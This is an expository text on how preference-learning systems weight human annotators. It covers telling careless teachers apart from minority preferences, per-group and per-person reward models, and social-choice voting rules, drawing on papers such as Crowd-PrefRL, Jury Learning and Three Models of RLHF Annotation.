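Both safeguards leave gaps. A constraint on questions guarantees that the learner asks people, but it can still give their answers little weight. In the feedback example, the minority supplies 30% of the answers and gets only 11% of the weight. An audit would find nothing if people who like gentle feedback were spread evenly across ages, countries and levels of education. Even if it found that one group had a lower average β, the developer wouldn't know whether that group made more mistakes or wanted something different.

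### Equal weights are not neutral

A developer could avoid the discount by giving every answer the same weight, but then the most prolific teachers would have the most influence, like the few crowdworkers who supplied most of Anthropic's early data. Equal weights also commit the developer to a voting rule they might not have chosen. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences implies some rule for making collective decisions. With pooled answers, that rule is roughly Borda count.

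Careless answers can also outvote a minority. In the earlier question, 58% of teachers prefer B, including the whole minority. Suppose that for every 100 careful teachers there are 20 who always pick the longer response, which here is A. If length is unrelated to what the majority wants on other questions, these 20 agree with the fitted reward about half the time, so their reliability weight is close to zero.

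| How the developer treats the answers | Share for B |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for everyone | 47.0% |
| Weights based on agreement | 47.5% |
| Equal weights after removing the 20 careless teachers | 56.4% |

With equal weights, the careless teachers make A win. Weighting teachers by agreement removes the careless teachers' influence but also reduces the minority's, so A still wins. B wins only if the developer can identify the careless teachers by something other than disagreement, such as an attention test that they fail and the minority passes.

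## Telling mistakes from different preferences

In the writing assistant example, a careful teacher who wants gentle feedback agrees with the learned reward 66% of the time. So does a careless teacher who wants blunt feedback but picks the response they want only 66% of the time. A developer needs evidence other than these agreement rates to tell the two apart.

### Asking the same question again

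If each teacher's repeated answers are independent, the careless teacher gives the same answer twice 55% of the time, and the careful one 82% of the time. Suppose the developer repeats 20 questions and treats anyone with at least 14 matching answers as consistent. This rule misclassifies about 13% of teachers like the careless one and 5% of teachers like the careful one.

Asking a teacher the same question again doesn't reveal consistent mistakes, such as always picking the longer response. If the developer waits a year before asking again, a changed answer could be a mistake, or the teacher may have changed their mind.

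A developer can also look for mistakes without repeating any questions. A teacher who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot be following a single reward without error. Someone who guesses produces such a cycle in 25% of sets of three options, compared with 9% for someone who picks the option they want 90% of the time. This check compares each teacher's answers only with their own other answers, so it doesn't penalise unusual preferences. But it can't detect a teacher who always picks the longest response, because that never produces a cycle.

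### Testing facts and leaving taste alone

Gold questions that cover only facts can measure teachers' knowledge without measuring their values. For example, the developer of the writing assistant could ask which of two sentences contains a grammatical error and leave out questions about tone.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for teachers: extending the developer's judgement to new cases, supplying evidence, and exercising authority over what the system should do. Gold answers written by the developer suit the first role. When teachers represent a population's preferences or have authority to decide, the paper recommends against both gold answers and agreement scores, since nobody should expect such teachers to agree.

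A teacher's score on a factual test of grammar is a good reason to adjust their weight on grammar, but a poor reason to adjust it on tone. A teacher who knows grammar perfectly may still misjudge how a beginner will react to harsh criticism, and one who fails every grammar question may know exactly what kind of feedback they want.

### Explaining more and asking again

If a teacher changes their answer after learning a relevant fact, they probably gave the first answer because they didn't know that fact. But the wording of the fact may have persuaded them instead. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* cites a large literature showing that tiny changes in a question's wording can substantially alter people's answers.

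The developer can measure this effect by giving the same fact in different words to randomly chosen groups. Suppose that blunt feedback improves 60% of drafts, and that people who prefer gentle feedback answer a second time after reading one of these:

| Before the second answer, people read | People who change their answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% |
| Blunt feedback improves 60% of drafts | 40% |
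| Blunt feedback fails to improve 40% of drafts | 25% |

The first row shows what slips alone would produce if everyone picked the response they wanted 90% of the time. The two statements contain the same information, so the 15-point difference between them comes from the wording. Even the smaller change, from 18% to 25%, may partly reflect a wish to please whoever supplied the information.

Selective information is harder to detect. A developer who mentions only the benefits of blunt feedback can talk people out of a considered preference without saying anything false. Asking a supporter of each side to choose some of the facts would reduce this risk.

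### Asking for reasons

Written reasons are most useful when someone can check them. If a teacher rejects a reply because it gives the wrong dose, the developer can look up the dose. If the reason is that the reply is too long, the developer can check whether the same teacher usually picks shorter ones. A teacher who always picks the longer reply may sincerely write that it is more thorough. To test that claim, the developer can ask the teacher to choose between a short, thorough reply and a long, repetitive one.

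A reason such as "this one is kinder" is harder to check, but it shows which question the teacher was answering. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* criticises the InstructGPT instructions for telling annotators to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless without specifying whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. The paper suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree. A clearer question might be what best fits company policy, what most people would find offensive, or what the system should be unable to produce. One person could answer these three questions differently without changing their preferences.

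Some disagreements also disappear when teachers can say that both responses are acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines what a learned target measures when a prompt has several acceptable responses. Two teachers who pick opposite responses may each be content with the other's choice. A developer who asks only which response is better can't distinguish them from two teachers who each find the other's choice unacceptable.

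If teachers still disagree after all these tests, they probably have different preferences, though a bias that neither information nor reflection can change would produce the same result.

### One reward for each group

A learner can represent divergent preferences by giving each group of teachers its own reward and each teacher a reliability within the group. If teacher k belongs to group g, the formula becomes

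P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_k × (R_g(i) − R_g(j))))

The learner usually doesn't know who belongs to which group, so it alternates between two steps, much as Dawid and Skene's method does:

1. It calculates how probable each teacher's answers are under each group's reward, multiplies by the group's share of all teachers, and rescales the results into probabilities of membership.
2. It refits each group's reward and share, counting each teacher in proportion to their probability of membership, and re-estimates each teacher's β.

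Suppose the learner has already learned the preferences of the blunt and gentle groups, and a new teacher prefers the gentle reply on two disputed questions. Each answer is nine times as probable from a teacher in the gentle group as from one in the blunt group. The gentle group contains 30% of the teachers, so the odds that the new teacher is in it are 9 × 9 × 0.3/0.7, or about 35 to 1. The learner can then measure the teacher's accuracy against the gentle group's preferences. This accuracy is 90% instead of 66%, which raises the teacher's log-odds weight from 0.66 to 2.20.

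It is harder to decide how many groups there are. Suppose four teachers give identical answers to six unrelated questions, and a fifth, Gita, agrees with them on three:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | L | R | L | L | R | L |
| Gita | L | L | L | R | R | R |

Gita may want the same as the others and be guessing. Each of her answers then has a probability of 50%, and all six together have a probability of 1/64, or 1.6%. Or she may be a group of one, who picks what she wants 90% of the time. Before seeing her answers, the learner has no idea what she wants, so each answer again has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, and the two explanations fit equally well.

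A learner that uses maximum likelihood misses this tie because it chooses Gita's reward after seeing her answers. The chosen reward matches all six answers and gives them a probability of 0.9⁶, or 53%, but the learner could have fitted any of the 64 possible sets of answers equally well. Without a penalty for each extra reward, it will tend to put every unusual teacher in a separate group.

More evidence can break the tie. Gita is about 19 times as likely to give the same six answers a second time if she is careful as if she is guessing. If another teacher, Hugo, independently gives the same six answers as Gita, that is equally strong evidence for a second group. Neither result would show whether the group has a different preference or is making a shared mistake.

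### Looking for a minority in a crowd

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) looks for groups of teachers by comparing their answers. All the teachers judge the same pairs of robot movements, and the learner records each answer as +1 or −1. It then calculates the covariance between each pair of teachers' answers. This equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1) if the two teachers share a reward, make independent errors and have accuracies p and q, and if each option is right equally often. The learner uses an existing technique, the Spectral Meta-Learner, to find the weight for each teacher that best accounts for these covariances, and takes the weighted vote as the crowd's answer.

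In simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, whose error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%, the weighted vote made fewer mistakes than a simple majority in about 90% of cases. The improvement was usually less than four percentage points, but it was larger when people differed more in accuracy.

To test whether the weights reveal a minority, the researchers simulated 15 people who judged a hopping robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward fast and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 steps of training, the robot tended to do one or the other, and a weight of roughly zero was the dividing line between the two groups. After 100,000 steps, the robot had learned to do both. The groups then agreed about which movements were better, and the weights no longer separated them.

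A larger test with 150 people, 40 of them in the minority, had the same outcome. At 25,000 steps, an automatic method that penalizes extra clusters found two clusters of weights. The researchers combined the answers within each cluster and got labels that were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority. At 100,000 steps, the method found only one cluster. The people still wanted different things, but the questions no longer forced them to choose. A developer looking for a minority therefore needs questions on which it would disagree with the majority.

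Someone can get a low weight because they belong to a minority or because they are careless. In a large crowd like the writing assistant's, this technique would give a careful minority member about 59% of a careful majority member's weight. A careless majority member who picks what they want only 74% of the time would get the same weight. The learner could tell the two apart by checking how often people with low weights agree with each other. Two careful minority members give the same answer 82% of the time, while two majority members this careless do so only 61% of the time.

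The technique's inventors described the small groups it can detect as cartels that try to steer the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues reinterpret a cartel as a minority with different goals. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a developer needs outside evidence to know whether a group is trying to distort the result or just has different goals. The method also requires every person to judge every pair, which would be expensive for a chatbot, and the researchers have tested it only on simulated people.

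### One reward for each person

A learner can adjust the reward to each person instead of sorting people into groups. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train one network to turn a few of a person's comparisons into a short list of numbers, z, with an estimate of its uncertainty. A second network uses z to calculate that person's reward for a given response. Training improves predictions of the person's other comparisons, while a penalty keeps z close to a common starting distribution unless the comparisons justify moving it.

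The researchers tested the method on invented users, because they knew of no large, realistic dataset of diverse people's preferences. Some users ranked four kinds of pet differently. Others judged chatbot responses by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows how often each reward model, built on the small language model GPT-2, predicted the preferred response:

| Users | Pooling | Personal rewards |
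|---|---|---|
| Two rankings of pets, disputed pairs only | 63% | 100% |
| Two kinds of chatbot user | 50% | 75% |
| Four kinds of chatbot user | 53% | 61% |

Pooling had little chance of working here because the researchers had removed the pairs of chatbot responses on which all users agreed. In the remaining pairs, different kinds of users often preferred different responses.

The method assumes that the comparisons used to find z represent the person accurately. When the researchers reversed a quarter of these answers, the method still did better than earlier ones, especially if each person gave more answers. When they reversed half, the answers contained no information about the user, and the method did about as well as pooling. This is a sensible way to treat carelessness, since someone who answers at random gets the reward of an average user. But a false belief that affects many answers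 would look like a personal taste, and the chatbot would learn to go along with it.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses several rewards but doesn't track who gave each answer. Four reward networks score a robot's movements, and a fifth network, the router, weights their scores. On six movement tasks judged by 100 annotators, robots trained this way scored 83.5 on average, compared with 77.4 for the same design with a single reward network. (The paper gives the first average as 84.3, which doesn't match its individual results.) The advantage was negligible with ten annotators and grew as more took part, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same.

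The researchers attribute this to the variety of annotators' criteria. But the router's only input is the movement, so two annotators who disagree about the same pair get the same prediction. The networks can learn that different criteria suit different movements, but not that two people want different things. When the researchers reversed an extra 30% of the answers at random, the method kept 88% of its original score, compared with 74% for the single network. Random reversals contain no second preference to learn, so at least part of the advantage must have another cause.

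### Careless or indifferent

Giving each person a separate reward brings back the ambiguity of scale, as Freedman (2026) makes explicit in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. Her system describes each person's reward as a weighted mixture of a few shared components. Suppose the components are accuracy and kindness, and one person's weights are 2 and 1 while another's are 0.4 and 0.2. Both people rank any set of replies in the same order, but the second person's choices follow a curve with a fifth of the slope. That person may be careless or may care less about both qualities, and we can't tell which from their choices.

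Freedman avoids the problem by using each personal reward to rank the candidate replies, then choosing the winner with a voting rule. Only the order matters, so neither care nor strength of feeling gives anyone extra votes. This prevents reliability weights from reducing a minority's influence, but it also means that low-income students who badly need information about grants have no more influence per person than those who would slightly prefer not to see it. Carelessness still does some harm, because the learner needs more answers from a careless person to find out how they would rank the replies.

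### Competence or an equal say

A learner that knows what each person wants still has to combine their preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that social choice theory should help developers decide whom to ask, what kind of feedback to collect and how to aggregate it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes alignment as partly a search for fair principles for including people's different values.

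The case for weighting teachers by competence is strong when a question has a right answer. If a pharmacist and a patient disagree about a safe dose, giving them equal votes makes the answer less accurate, which harms the patient too. Both want the correct dose, so giving the pharmacist more weight doesn't override anyone's preferences.

The argument for weighting teachers by competence doesn't carry over to preferences. No teacher can be more accurate than another about whether feedback ought to be gentle, so there is no competence to weight. The political philosopher David Estlund denies that knowing better entitles someone to rule. Knowing more about cancer than a patient doesn't give a doctor the right to decide what the patient should want to hear. If expertise gives no one a greater claim, the natural starting point is to give every teacher an equal say.

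However, giving annotators equal weights doesn't guarantee the public an equal say. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the developer agrees to be bound by their judgments. People who happen to accept paid labelling work are unlikely to be such a sample. According to the paper, developers have no moral need to consult the public about some choices, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral.

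The main difficulty is that many questions mix facts and values. Suppose the reassuring reply about a lump comforts 49 patients out of 50 but leads the other one to put off an examination. Doctors are the right people to estimate those numbers, but their training doesn't teach them how much comfort would justify one delayed diagnosis. A single comparison between the two replies combines both judgements, so neither competence weights nor equal weights suit it.

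*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends that developers ask about each part separately, with different teachers and different checks for each. This leaves open how much each part should count when they conflict, as the paper acknowledges, and someone has to make that value judgment.

Some questions do not fit this division. The people a harm would affect have a claim to be heard, and they may also be the only ones who can foresee it, so their answers are evidence as well. A question can also have a factual answer and still involve more than facts. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a matter of fact, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* would have a representative group decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on it or refuse to answer. Experts can disagree about facts too. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a misinformation study in which three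 professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages they judged.

### Choosing a jury and a voting rule

Gordon and colleagues require the developer to state whose judgement counts. Their system for detecting toxic comments predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly selects annotators who fit that description, predicts their ratings and reports a typical verdict. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the decision.

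Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries. People who weren't white had 2.9 times as much representation on these juries as in the original dataset, and non-binary people had 31.5 times as much. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined ratings. Predicting what a juror would usually say removes some of their random mistakes, but their consistent mistakes still affect the verdict.

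Choosing the jury doesn't settle the outcome, because the voting rule matters too. Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by giving them different moral weights, such as more weight on authority in the 16th century. Juries of 30 then chose between numbered answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The table gives the most frequent winner on gender equality over 200 randomly drawn juries:

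| Jury | Most first choices | Instant runoff | Borda count | Most head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 20th century | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 21st century | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. With a mixed jury, two of the four rules usually picked the 16th-century jury's favourite, and the other two usually picked the 20th-century jury's. Over all three questions, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from one century, but in only one of three when they came from all the centuries. The experiment shows that the choice of rule can decide the result even when the learner has estimated each juror's preferences fairly well. It can't show how often the rule would matter with real people, because Freedman wrote the moral weights by hand.

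A developer who picks both the jury and the rule keeps much of the power that the jury appears to have. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* compares a genuine transfer of authority to a government setting up an independent agency and then leaving it alone. It also warns that a developer could claim to defer to a representative group while still controlling its decisions. The group would then seem partly responsible for any harm, even though most of the responsibility would be the developer's.
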